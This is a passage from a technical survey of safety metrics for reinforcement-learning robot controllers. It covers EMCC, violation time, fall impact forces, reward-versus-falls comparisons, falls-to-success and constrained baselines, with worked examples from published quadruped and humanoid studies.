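MCC(D) = max over τ in D of (d_τ / l_τ)

EMCC = average of MCC(D) over all batches

In 50-step episodes, the two paths would score 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and report the average of only the worst 10% of batches in each.

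EMCC divides by the episode's length so that agents don't look safe just because their episodes end early. The team's example is a simulated one-legged hopper with a speed limit. If it falls over after a few steps, the episode ends and no more cost can build up. In the first third of training, a version of TRPO with a Lagrangian weight on cost had a lower episodic cost than SAC-LB, which uses a penalty that steepens near the limit. But the TRPO version's episodes were also much shorter, and SAC-LB did better on EMCC, scoring 0.76 against 0.85. The cost rate also corrects for short episodes because it divides by the number of steps, but only EMCC reflects how long violations last without a break.

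Methods with the same cost rate can differ in EMCC. On the hardest level of a simple navigation task, CPO and another constrained method, WCSAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. These are averages over only three seeds. A low EMCC doesn't guarantee safety. The TRPO version had the lowest EMCC on the same level, 0.19, because it took a short route straight across the forbidden zone. Its finished policy had a cost of 9 per episode, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the episodic cost.

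EMCC is a poor measure of falls. A fall that ends the episode has a cost at only one step, so the episode's value is 1 divided by its length. If every batch contained a fall, controller A would score 0.01 and controller B 0.002. A controller that fell at step 100 once per batch and otherwise walked perfectly would score as badly as A, which falls every time.

All these measures summarise costs after the event. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, argue for a limit that applies at every state the robot visits. At each step, the expected discounted cost from then on must be at most δ, which they set to 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps ahead contributes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so the rule forbids any action that leads to it. It also forbids a 20% chance of a fall 50 steps ahead, which contributes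 0.12, but allows a 10% chance, which contributes 0.06. The rule is stricter than an average over episodes because safe stretches cannot make up for dangerous ones. It still permits some risk, and it permits more when the danger is further ahead.

### Violations without a fall

A robot can stay upright and still wear out its motors or lose its grip on the ground. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues measured such violations for their lunar robot, a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a six-joint arm. It had to walk towards a target and bring the end of its arm to a given position and angle. The team trained it with Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, constraints as terminations.

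They divided the constraints into two kinds. Hard constraints cover events that could end a mission: a tilt above 90 degrees, contact on any part other than the feet, and excessive impact force on a foot. A single hard violation removes all later reward. Soft constraints cover joint torque and speed, walking speed, leg posture, stumbling and slipping. A soft violation removes at most a quarter of later reward, so the robot may break a soft constraint if the gain in task reward is large enough.

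The team ran 5,000 simulated robots for one 10-second episode each on easy, rough ground, and none violated a hard constraint. A violation would not have ended an episode, so early endings could not have hidden later violations. The episodes total about 14 hours of simulated operation, and a confidence bound would still allow a small failure rate. The result applies only to easy ground, not to the 30-degree crater slopes in the team's other tests.

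Soft constraints need a different measure because violations can be brief and frequent. The team reports violation time, the percentage of the episode during which the robot exceeds a limit. This equals the cost rate of a finished policy when each step in violation has a cost of 1. For comparison, they trained a second policy with the hard constraints but none of the soft ones.

| Limit exceeded | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
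|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% of the time | 13.92% |
| Hip torque | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The largest benefit is at the knees, where torque was above the limit 0.006% of the time instead of 13.92%. Over all 5,000 episodes, that is about three seconds instead of almost two hours. A fall count would not show this difference. The hip torque limit made no difference, so a controller with many constraints does not necessarily benefit from each one.

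Violation time can be high because the task conflicts with the limit. This explains the walking-speed figure better than poor training does. The limit was 0.25 metres per second, and the most distant targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot that stayed within the limit would need the full ten seconds to cover that distance and would have no time left to position the arm.

Violation times also rise on difficult ground. On the hardest hills, the policy with all constraints exceeded the knee-torque limit 0.022% of the time, which is still very little but seven times as often as on the easiest hills. Posture violations rose from 5.22% to 8.16%. A report of violation times therefore needs to describe the test ground.

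Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge that violation time ignores how far the robot exceeds a limit. A torque one percent above the limit counts as much as a torque twice the limit, although the second is much more likely to damage a motor. EMCC has the same problem because it measures only how long a violation lasts. Reporting the peak torque alongside the violation time would show how far the robot exceeded the limit.

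### How hard the robot lands

Fall counts have the same limitation, since a gentle collapse and a crash each count as one fall. Simulated training often doesn't record the difference. On the Go1, for example, an episode can end when the body sinks to 0.22 metres, before it hits the ground. Measuring the impact matters more for humanoids, because they are tall and often carry cameras and delicate hands.

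In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to take over when a humanoid can no longer avoid a fall and to limit the damage. They simulated more than 5,000 falls of a Unitree G1 and recorded the highest load in each. One comparison method left the ordinary walking policy running until the end. Another switched the joints to a damping mode, in which they resist motion but do not hold a pose.

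| Measure, average per simulated fall | Walking policy | Damping mode | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Peak force inside a joint | 4,096 N | 2,844 N | 1,361 N |
| Peak contact force | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Contact on protected parts, such as head and hands | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

The robot falls in every trial, so SafeFall, damping mode and the walking policy would all have the same fall count. Yet SafeFall reduced peak joint torque by 78.4% and peak contact force by 68.3% compared with the walking policy, and by 57% and 59% compared with damping mode, which takes almost no effort to implement. SafeFall's contact force averaged 1,279 newtons with a standard deviation of 1,008, so some falls were still hard.

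The 78.4% and 68.3% reductions in torque and contact force come from simulation, although the abstract gives them right after mentioning a physical G1. On the real robot, the team measured peak impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) over 100 milliseconds. It was 286.1 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367.1 in damping mode, a reduction of 22.1%. In simulation, where the team calculated impulse over a single time step, it was 18% lower than in damping mode. The two impulse reductions roughly agree, but the team did not test the much larger reductions in torque and contact force on the real robot.

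A protective policy also needs a definition of a fall that starts before impact, because it has to act by then. Meng and colleagues trained a separate network to predict falls. In each recorded fall, they labelled the first two thirds as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and ignored the part in between. Labelling the last 0.1 seconds as falling gave 0.29 seconds of warning on average, and 0.04% of stable states set off a false alarm. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds gave 0.70 seconds of warning, but false alarms rose to 0.16%.

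These false-alarm rates are per state, and the network checks the robot 50 times a second. The version the team highlights has a rate of 0.06%, which would mean 108 wrongly classified states an hour. The number of false alarms would probably be lower, since several wrong states in a row make one alarm, and the test recordings all came from robots under disturbance. The network raised no false alarms when the team gently pushed the real robot. Still, a rate per hour of ordinary walking would be much more useful to a user than a percentage of states.

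Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a broader test, also for the G1. It has 162 configurations. In 72, someone pushes a standing robot, with three strengths, eight directions and three points of contact. In another 72, the push hits a walking robot, and in the remaining 18, one motor fails while the robot walks. The team ran each configuration about 100 times per method and measured three kinds of potential damage:

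- contact force on each part of the body;
- motion energy, ½mv² for each part, which indicates how much damage a collision could do; and
- actuation impulse, which despite its name is the speed at which a joint moves towards its end stop once it is within the last 5% of its range.

The learned falling policy had the lowest contact force and motion energy, but holding the default pose had the lowest actuation impulse. Switching off all motors was worst on all three measures. The ordinary standing and walking policy had higher contact forces than holding the default pose, so continuing to run a walking policy during a fall can make the fall worse.

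The two humanoid teams also chose different parts to protect. During training, Meng and colleagues weighted forces on the head and hands by 1,000 and forces on the torso by 0.5, and their robot learned to turn its hands away and land on its torso or elbows. Shi and colleagues treated the head, torso and pelvis as critical, and their robot learned to brace itself with its arms, which increased the force on its wrists. Each policy would probably score worse on the other team's measure. Which landing is better depends on whether the robot has expensive hands or expensive electronics in its torso.

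## Combining falls and reward in one comparison

The controller with the higher return often falls more, so listing each controller's falls and return separately doesn't settle which is best. Researchers combine the two numbers in several ways, and the choice can change which controller ranks first. Suppose a team trains three controllers for the same walking robot, each for 1,000 episodes. A is fast but unsteady, B is slightly slower and much steadier, and C barely moves. In the table, R is the final return and F is the number of falls during training. A has no safety measures, so it serves as the unconstrained baseline.

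| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | R | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | A |
| Falls alone | F | 100 | 20 | 1 | C |
| Highest reward within a limit of 25 falls | largest R with F ≤ 25 | over the limit | 900 | 100 | B |
| Normalised reward minus normalised falls | R/1,000 − F/100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.09 | B |
| Reward-to-falls ratio | R/F | 10 | 45 | 100 | C |
| Return counted only within the limit | R if F ≤ 25, otherwise 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | B |

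### Plotting reward against falls

The least selective comparison plots each controller as a point, with falls on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. Controller X dominates controller Y if R_X ≥ R_Y and F_X ≤ F_Y, with at least one inequality strict. B would dominate a fourth controller with a reward of 850 and 40 falls, so there would be no reason to choose that controller. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the plot doesn't rule out any of them.

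Moving from B to A gains 100 points of reward but adds 80 falls, or 1.25 points per extra fall. Moving from C to B gains 800 points but adds 19 falls, or about 42 points per extra fall. B is the best choice for anyone who considers a fall as bad as losing 1.25 to 42 points of reward. A laboratory that can estimate its repair costs may be able to tell whether its own value for a fall is in that range without calculating it exactly.

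Daneshmand and colleagues plotted SafeExplorer against other methods this way, and none dominated it on any of the three robots. That is a weak claim by itself, since C passes the same test. A robot that stands still and never falls can only be dominated by another robot that never falls. The Go1 result is much stronger, because SafeExplorer dominated all five baselines in the main comparison. It did not dominate one of its simplified versions, which kept the recovery steps in the gradient. That version earned 9% more reward (6,004 against 5,509) but fell 3.4 times as often.

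Small differences can also prevent dominance. On Ant, SafeExplorer earned 2.3 times as much reward as CPO but does not dominate it, because SafeExplorer averaged 866 falls and CPO averaged 838. That gap of 28 falls is tiny beside SafeExplorer's standard deviation of 718. Readers can see this in a plot that includes the spread between runs, but not in a list of which methods dominate which.

### The highest reward within a limit

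A limit on falls gives a single winner without requiring a decision about how much reward to subtract for each fall. As in a constrained Markov decision process, the winner is the controller with the highest reward among those within the limit. B wins with a limit of 25 falls, but C would win with a limit of 10 and A with a limit of 100. The limit should therefore be based on the robot's intended use, not on the results.

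Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *CRAX* to compare seven safe-learning methods and plain PPO. CRAX is a set of eight simulated safety tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, that runs on a graphics processor. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and the team estimates it would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used collection of such tasks. In one CRAX task, a humanoid has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and in another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. Most of the costs measure violations like these rather than falls.

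The team trained each method for 500 million steps per task, with ten seeds, and called a policy safe if its average cost per test episode was below 25. A method's "wins" are the tasks on which it had the highest reward among the safe methods, and its "safe%" is the share of tasks on which it was safe. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and difficulty.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Safe% |
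|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a weight on it | 2 | 96 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts that weight more responsively | 1 | 79 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the policy how much of its allowance is left | 1 | 25 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 6 | 83 |
| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 3 | 58 |

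The two columns give very different rankings. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 cases but won only two, while P3O had the most wins but was unsafe in more than a quarter of cases. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but both depend on a sharp cut-off. On the easiest version of a task in which a ball rolls between goals, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, but PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Near misses like this are likely because a good constrained solver settles close to the cost limit, and which side it ends up on is partly a matter of chance.

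A count of wins also leaves out how large each win was. On the hardest version of the six-legged task, P3O won with a reward of 0.1. Four other methods were also safe, with rewards of 0.0, and PPO earned 15.6, but its cost was far too high. None of the five safe policies had learned to walk usefully, but all five counted as safe and P3O was credited with a win. Safe% thus has the same weakness as a raw fall count, because a robot that does nothing can score well on it.

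A limit that is too loose causes a different problem, because the task then compares the methods on reward alone. PPO, which ignores costs, won the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid has to stay below a low ceiling. Its cost of 20.2 was already within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it by 10 increased it, so the reward at one limit is a poor guide to the reward at another.

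The winner can also change with the training settings. FOCOPS won the easiest block-pushing task with a reward of 64.3, against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. In a separate three-seed test, the team lowered a general PPO setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian then earned a reward of 81.2 with a cost of 24.9, which would have won the task.

### Normalised scores

Rewards from different tasks can't simply be averaged. On the easiest levels in CRAX, the winning reward was 9,137 on a two-legged walking task and 16.6 on the six-legged one, so the two-legged task would dominate almost any average. Normalising avoids this by dividing each reward or fall count by a reference value from the same task, such as the baseline's reward R₀ or fall count F₀. B then has a normalised reward of 0.9 and normalised falls of 0.2, so it kept 90% of the baseline's reward with 20% of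 the falls.

To turn these into a single score, one can subtract the normalised falls, multiplied by a weight w:

score = R/R₀ − w · F/F₀

With w = 1, B has the highest score, 0.70. A leads if w is below 0.125, and C leads if w is above about 4.2. These are the same limits as 1.25 and 42 points per fall, in different units. Normalising makes tasks easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how much a fall should count against reward.

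A weak baseline makes normalised rewards look impressive. On Ant, where PPO never learned the task, SafeExplorer's normalised reward would be 10.4. The score also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose the team adds a bonus of 1 point for every step the robot stays up, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Ignoring the steps lost to falls, the three rewards rise to 2,000, 1,900 and 1,100. C's normalised reward jumps from 0.10 to 0.55, although its behaviour is the same. Such bonuses are common, and the Go1 reward in the SafeExplorer experiments includes one of exactly this size. A better formula subtracts the reward R_s of a robot that stands still:

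(R − R_s) / (R₀ − R_s)

A motionless robot now scores 0 and the baseline scores 1, whatever the bonus.

Normalised scores can also cover the whole of training. Tomilin and colleagues calculated two of them from the learning curves, where R(t) and C(t) are the reward and cost per episode after t steps, d is the cost limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁:

reward efficiency = 1/(R* · (T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ R(t) dt

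cumulative violation = 1/(d · (T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

R* is the best final reward on that task among the safe-learning methods. A method that reaches R* almost at once and stays there has a reward efficiency close to 1, and one that climbs steadily from zero to R* has an efficiency of 0.5. Cumulative violation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, as a fraction of the limit. Costs below the limit count as zero violation, so they don't offset earlier violations. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost is 50 for the first half of training and 20 for the second half, the cumulative violation is 0.5.

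The team calculated these scores for four methods on the easiest levels. P3O learned fastest, with a mean reward efficiency of 0.59, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its cost during training exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average. The table of wins and safe% doesn't show this because P3O's finished policy was safe. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout training on that task, but it had barely learned to move. Cumulative violation therefore needs to appear beside reward efficiency. Another weakness of reward efficiency is that adding a better method to the comparison raises R* and lowers every other method's score.

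### The reward-to-falls ratio

Dividing reward by falls builds in a very strong preference for low fall counts, even without an explicit limit or weight, because halving the falls raises the ratio as much as doubling the reward. C ranks first with a ratio of 100, even though it has a ninth of B's reward. A second fall would halve C's ratio to 50, and a third would put it behind B. A robot that never fell would have an infinite ratio as long as its reward was positive, and a survival bonus alone would be enough to make it positive.

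The same problem affects real results on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer earned 3,855 with 15.3 falls, a ratio of 252, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,743 with 9 falls, a ratio of 305. PPO-Lagrangian ranks first by this ratio because it had about six fewer falls in 8 million steps, a difference well within the variation between runs, even though it earned 29% less reward. The ratio also depends on the length of training. Final reward is measured per episode, while falls accumulate over the whole run, so a longer run lowers the ratio even if the policy stays the same.

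### Counting safe successes

If the task has a clear goal, researchers can count the episodes in which the robot reached it without breaking a limit. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, call this the safe goal count:

safe goal count = Σᵢ 1(goal reached in episode i, and Cⱼ(τᵢ) ≤ bⱼ for every constraint j)

The function 1(·) is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, τᵢ is episode i, and bⱼ is the limit on cost j. The safe goal rate is the share of episodes that meet the condition. Each limit applies to every episode separately, not to the average across episodes.

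Girstl and colleagues tested the measure in a simple two-dimensional maze, not on a legged robot. Each step in a forbidden cell added 1 to the safety cost, which was limited to 5 per episode. In mazes with two or three rooms, most methods either earned a high reward but incurred a high safety cost, or stayed safe and earned little. Both kinds of failure lower the safe goal rate. Only their own method, SafeDSR, had a safe goal rate above 60% with two rooms and above 30% with three. In the one-room maze, two Lagrangian methods exceeded 80%, while SafeDSR reached about 70%. The comparison somewhat favours SafeDSR, because they tuned it for these tests and left most rival methods at their default settings.

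Which walking controller scores best can depend on how the goal is defined. Suppose the goal is to walk 10 metres without falling. A might succeed in 700 of 1,000 episodes, B in 800, and C in none because it is too slow. If the distance is cut to 1 metre, C might succeed in 990 episodes and beat both. Matching a commanded speed has no natural endpoint, so a team would have to choose one.

The count also favors faster agents when training has a fixed number of steps. In 500,000 steps, an agent that needs 50 steps per episode makes 10,000 attempts, while one that needs 100 steps makes 5,000. If both have the same safe goal rate, the first agent's count is twice as high. The rate corrects for this, but neither the count nor the rate reflects how far an episode exceeded the limit, and violation time doesn't either.

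### Counting return only within the limit

A related score equals the reward if the controller stays within the limit and zero if it exceeds it. A scores 0, B 900 and C 100. Unlike a count of wins, this score would give P3O almost no credit for its win with a reward of 0.1. It still has the sharp cut-off, so FOCOPS would drop from 37.2 to 0 on the rolling-ball task because its cost was 25.1.

The score also depends on whether the team applies the limit to each run or to the average. Suppose a method earns 900 in all ten of its runs, with 20 falls in five of them and 28 in the other five. The average is 24 falls, so the method scores 900 if the limit applies to the average. If the limit applies to each run, the five runs with 28 falls count as zero and the method scores only 450. The per-run limit is stricter and suits a laboratory with one robot, because its result will come from one run,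 not the average of ten.

When rewards are negative, a score that gives unsafe policies 0 can rank them above safe ones. In one of the CRAX tests on block-pushing, PPOSauté earned a reward of −5.1 at a cost of 4.0, well within the limit. With a different setting, it earned 54.7 but exceeded the limit, at a cost of 84.5. The unsafe policy would score 0 and rank above the safe one, which would score −5.1. Giving every unsafe policy the worst possible score, or ranking it below all safe ones, prevents this.

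### Falls-to-success

All the measures so far compare controllers after a fixed amount of training. Daneshmand and colleagues instead count how many times a robot falls before it becomes good at the task, a number they call falls-to-success. They calculate it for each seed in four steps.

1. Choose a reward bar that counts as success.
2. Smooth the learning curve with a trailing mean, the average of the most recent logged rewards. The window covers about 5% of the logged points, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 25.
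3. Find the first point at which the trailing mean reaches the bar and then stays at or above it for a full window.
4. Read off the total number of falls up to that point. If the log has no fall count for exactly that step, estimate it from the counts just before and after.

For example, suppose the bar is 900, the window is three points, and the rewards logged every 100,000 steps are 700, 850, 1,000, 950, 880 and 1,020. The trailing mean is 850 at the third point, then 933, 943 and 950. It first passes the bar at the fourth point, so the robot succeeds after 400,000 steps. The dip to 880 doesn't matter because the trailing mean stays above the bar. If the log shows 50 falls at 390,000 steps and 60 at 410,000, falls-to-success is 55 by linear interpolation.

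The requirement to stay above the bar prevents a single lucky evaluation from counting as success. Without this requirement, SafeExplorer's falls-to-success on the Go1 would drop from 154 to 120, but plain PPO would succeed on all ten seeds instead of five.

Some runs never reach the success threshold. If these runs were scored by their total falls over training, a robot that never moves would score 0, the best possible result, without ever having done the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat a failed run as censored. If it had 300 falls by the end of training, they conclude only that success would have taken at least 300. They report how many seeds succeeded, the average falls-to-success for those seeds (an interquartile mean, which leaves out the extremes), and a lower bound that includes the failed runs. A robot that never moves would then be reported as having 0 successes out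 of 10.

The average number of falls across successful seeds can mislead if it is reported without the number of successes. A method that succeeded on one seed out of ten, after five falls, would look better than a method that succeeded on all ten after an average of six.

| Robot | Bar | SafeExplorer's successful seeds | Its falls-to-success | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 4,500 | 10 of 10 | 154 | None succeeded on more than 5 seeds |
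| Ant | 2,250 | 10 of 10 | 24 | None succeeded on any seed |
| HalfCheetah | 4,800 | 3 of 10 | 27 | The best succeeded on 5 seeds |

The Go1 and Ant results are strong. On the Go1, the lower bounds on the baselines' falls were 10 to 246 times SafeExplorer's 154. The team chose both of these bars itself, but on Ant, a wide range of bars would have separated SafeExplorer's mean reward of 2,698 from the best baseline's 1,530.

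However, falls-to-success leaves out falls that happen after the robot reaches the reward threshold. On Ant, SafeExplorer needed about 24 falls to reach the threshold but averaged 866 over the whole run. The two figures use different kinds of average, but most of the falls probably came after the robot had succeeded. Falls-to-success suits a team that will stop training at the threshold, while total falls matter more for a team that will continue. The rewards are also mixed-policy returns, so a run can reach the threshold while still relying on the recovery policy.

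The HalfCheetah bar of 4,800 is the weak point. It is the conventional score for solving the standard version of the task, which is easier because it has no failure test. The bar is above the mean reward of every method in the main comparison, so success depends largely on which seeds happened to go well. SafeExplorer succeeded on three of ten seeds, and the team's port of Yang and colleagues' 2022 method, which leaves out the look-ahead, succeeded on five of ten. That difference is not statistically significant. The successful SafeExplorer runs had between 11 and 47 falls, and the port's had between 80 and 698. The team kept the bar because lowering it after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

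It solved this by repeating the calculation at seven bars for each robot. Suppose the invented controllers' learning curves give the following numbers of falls before reaching each bar.

| Bar | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 500 | 45 | 10 | Never |
| 850 | 70 | 16 | Never |
| 950 | 85 | Never | Never |

Controller C is best at the lowest bar, B at the two middle bars, and A at the highest, so someone choosing a single bar could make any of the three win.

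The real HalfCheetah results also change with the bar. At 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on all ten seeds with one fall, and CPO succeeded on nine with about one. SafeExplorer succeeded on nine with eight falls, so PPO-Lagrangian had both more successful seeds and fewer falls. From 2,850 upward, no method beat SafeExplorer on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian is therefore the better choice for a robot that only needs to run moderately well, but its mean final reward was 2,743, so it can't be expected to run much better than that. Testing only at 2,400 or only at 4,800 would not have shown this. With a range of bars, engineers can look up the performance their robot needs and see how often each method reaches it and with how many falls.

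## Baselines held to the same safety constraint

SafeExplorer's reductions in falls, from 21-fold on the Go1 to 255-fold on HalfCheetah, are all relative to plain PPO, which has no safety constraint. Any method designed to prevent falls should have fewer falls than plain PPO, so beating it is a minimum requirement. To find out whether a safety method is good, researchers have to compare it with other methods under the same safety constraint.

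### What an unconstrained baseline can show

The return of an unconstrained baseline estimates how much reward is available when safety is ignored, and its fall rate shows how dangerous the task is. If the baseline already falls less often than the limit allows, the limit has no effect, and the task can't be used to distinguish between safety methods.

A safe method that earns less than the baseline has not failed. Let R₀ be the highest return that any policy can reach, and R(h) the highest return among policies whose cost is at most h. Every policy in the second group is also in the first, so R(h) can't exceed R₀. The difference is the price of safety:

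price of safety at limit h = R₀ − R(h)

Dividing by R₀ gives it as a percentage. Nobody can calculate either quantity exactly for a walking robot, so researchers estimate both from trained policies.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) provide the numbers for such an estimate in *HASARD*, although their agents play a video game instead of walking. They built six safety tasks in Doom, each with three levels of difficulty, and trained PPO and five safe-learning methods for 500 million steps with five seeds. In Remedy Rush, one of the tasks, the agent collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to its safety cost. The limit appears to have been about 5 per episode, judging by where the constrained methods settled.

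| Remedy Rush | PPO's reward | PPO's cost | Best reward within the limit | Price of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 25% |
| Level 3 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 14.3 | 73% |

Ignoring safety pays about equally well at both levels, but keeping to the limit is far more expensive at level 3.

Some of that lost reward reflects poor learning, though. In a separate test, the team trained PPO-PID, a Lagrangian method, on level 3 for 300 million steps, and it earned a reward of 6.7. When they divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels, starting with the easiest, it earned 18.8 on level 3. Both policies stayed within the limit, so the first result greatly overstated how much reward is lost to safety. As long as the baseline is well trained, the measured loss is an upper estimate of the true loss.

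The unrestricted baseline is not always well trained. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO as setting an upper bound on reward, but on level 2 of Armament Burden, where agents carry weapons back to a base, PPO earned 4.2 and a version with a cost penalty earned 7.6. The best unrestricted policy can't earn less than a restricted one, so PPO had not found it. Overloaded agents move slowly in this task, so the penalty probably helped by discouraging them from carrying too much.

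The same thing happened on Ant in the SafeExplorer experiments. PPO earned 259, while the constrained solvers CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,153 and 1,530. PPO-Lagrangian with its weight λ at zero is just PPO, so the constraint alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold difference. Daneshmand and colleagues ran the constrained solvers in a separate software library that rescaled the robot's observations and rewards to a standard range, but trained plain PPO without rescaling. These different settings may account for much of the gap. Whatever the cause, PPO's 259 is not a usable estimate of R₀, and a negative price of safety is a good reason to check the baseline.

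### Comparing reward at equal safety

A fair comparison between safety methods has three steps.

1. Give every method the same definition of a violation and the same limit, in the same unit.
2. Test each finished system, with its recovery policy on if it will be on in use, and check that it meets the limit.
3. Compare reward among the methods that passed.

Checking that a constrained solver met the safety limit is easy to skip, because the solver takes the limit as an input and readers may assume that the result satisfies it. If the result exceeds the limit, its reward is weak evidence of what the solver could achieve safely.

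Some methods don't let researchers set a safety limit directly. A penalty method has a coefficient, the number of points it subtracts for each violation, and a recovery method has a trigger region, the set of states in which the recovery controller takes over. Researchers can train each method at several of these settings, plot reward against falls, and compare the methods where their fall rates are equal.

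| Method | Safety setting | Falls per 100 episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 12 | 1,000 |
| Penalty | 10 points per fall | 8 | 970 |
| Penalty | 50 points per fall | 4 | 890 |
| Penalty | 200 points per fall | 1 | 590 |
| Recovery policy | Small trigger region | 7 | 920 |
| Recovery policy | Medium trigger region | 5 | 900 |
| Recovery policy | Large trigger region | 2 | 840 |

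At 5 falls per 100 episodes, the recovery method has a return of 900. The penalty method has no result at 5, but a straight line between its results at 4 and 8 gives 910, which is slightly higher. At 2 falls, the line between its results at 1 and 4 gives 690, well below the recovery method's 840. Interpolation is approximate, so a careful team would train one more penalty policy to check it.

With the better method at each fall rate, the safety constraint lowers reward by 90 points (9%) at 5 falls per 100 episodes and by 160 points (16%) at 2 falls. Someone who had tried only the penalty method would have estimated a 31% loss at 2 falls.

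Without the sweep, the team could describe its recovery policy very differently depending on which penalty policy it chose as the baseline. With the large trigger region, the recovery policy earns 42% more reward than the strictest penalty policy, and it has 75% fewer falls but 13% less reward than the mildest. Both comparisons are true, but neither compares the methods at equal safety. When both methods have 2 falls, the recovery method earns 22% more reward.

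Daneshmand and colleagues ran this kind of sweep on SafeExplorer itself. They replaced its growing trigger radius with constant radii, set as fractions of the usual maximum, and trained ten seeds at each radius. Three of the Go1 settings show how much the results depend on the radius.

| Trigger radius on the Go1 | Reward | Falls in training | Fewer falls than PPO by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
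| Constant, half the maximum | 5,409 ± 92 | 390 ± 43 | 45 |
| Constant, three quarters | 5,558 ± 176 | 813 ± 290 | 21 |
| Constant, the maximum | 5,817 ± 127 | 1,466 ± 306 | 12 |
| Growing, the default | 5,509 ± 155 | 830 ± 216 | 21 |

The reduction in falls could thus have been 12-fold or 45-fold, with rewards within 6% of the default. The half-maximum radius looks like the better choice for a fragile robot, since it more than halves the falls for 2% less reward. Constant radii worked much worse on Ant. The smallest gave only 4 falls, but its reward was 990, compared with 2,698 for the growing radius. The larger ones led to between 8,200 and 25,700 falls. Rival methods should also be tested at several settings, because a single result may come from a poor setting of a good method.

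### Penalty baselines

A penalty baseline is the most common comparison and the easiest to get wrong. Each penalty coefficient gives one combination of reward and safety, so a study that tries only one shows a single point on the trade-off curve.

A single data point for PPOCost, the penalty method in HASARD, is weak evidence about penalties in general. The table compares it with PPO-PID on Armament Burden, where the limit appears to have been about 50.

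| Armament Burden | PPOCost: reward | PPOCost: cost | PPO-PID: reward | PPO-PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5.47 | 3.67 | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Level 2 | 7.59 | 6.20 | 5.50 | 50.30 |
| Level 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.78 | 33.89 |

On level 1, PPO-PID earned 64% more reward than PPOCost but had nearly 14 times the cost. PPOCost's cost was only about 7% of the limit, so with a smaller penalty coefficient it might have earned much more reward and still met the limit. On level 2, PPOCost had both higher reward and lower cost. On level 3, the PPOCost agent did almost nothing.

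In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies standing near neutral characters, PPOCost's penalty was far too weak. Its cost at level 1 was 24.0, compared with around 5 to 7 for the constrained methods. Its reward of 68.7 was well above PPO-PID's 43.3, but the two policies were not equally safe. A reader who saw only one of these tasks could conclude that penalties make the agent too cautious, work very well or allow far too much harm. The results differ because the size of the costs relative to the rewards varies between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues examined other cost scales separately, but their main comparison uses only one.

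A grid search makes the penalty baseline stronger. Researchers train with many penalty coefficients and keep the one that earns the most reward while respecting the safety limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) did this in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* for a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped. The task reward was forward speed, and a violation was any roll or pitch beyond 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so the robot could violate the limit without falling. They also searched for good settings for the other comparison methods, then trained each method for 500 episodes in more than ten runs.

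Their own method, ROGER, changes the weights on speed and tilt at every step. Let R̃₁ and R̃₂ be the estimated roll and pitch, and τ the tilt limit. The weight on speed is 1 − Δ, where

Δ = min( (R̃₁/τ)² + (R̃₂/τ)², 1 ).

The remaining weight, Δ, goes to the two tilt penalties, with more on the larger angle. Training therefore shifts from almost entirely speed when the robot is level to only reducing tilt when it reaches the limit.

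| Method on the simulated B1 | Violations during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward alone | Estimated at 85% | About 0.6 m/s |
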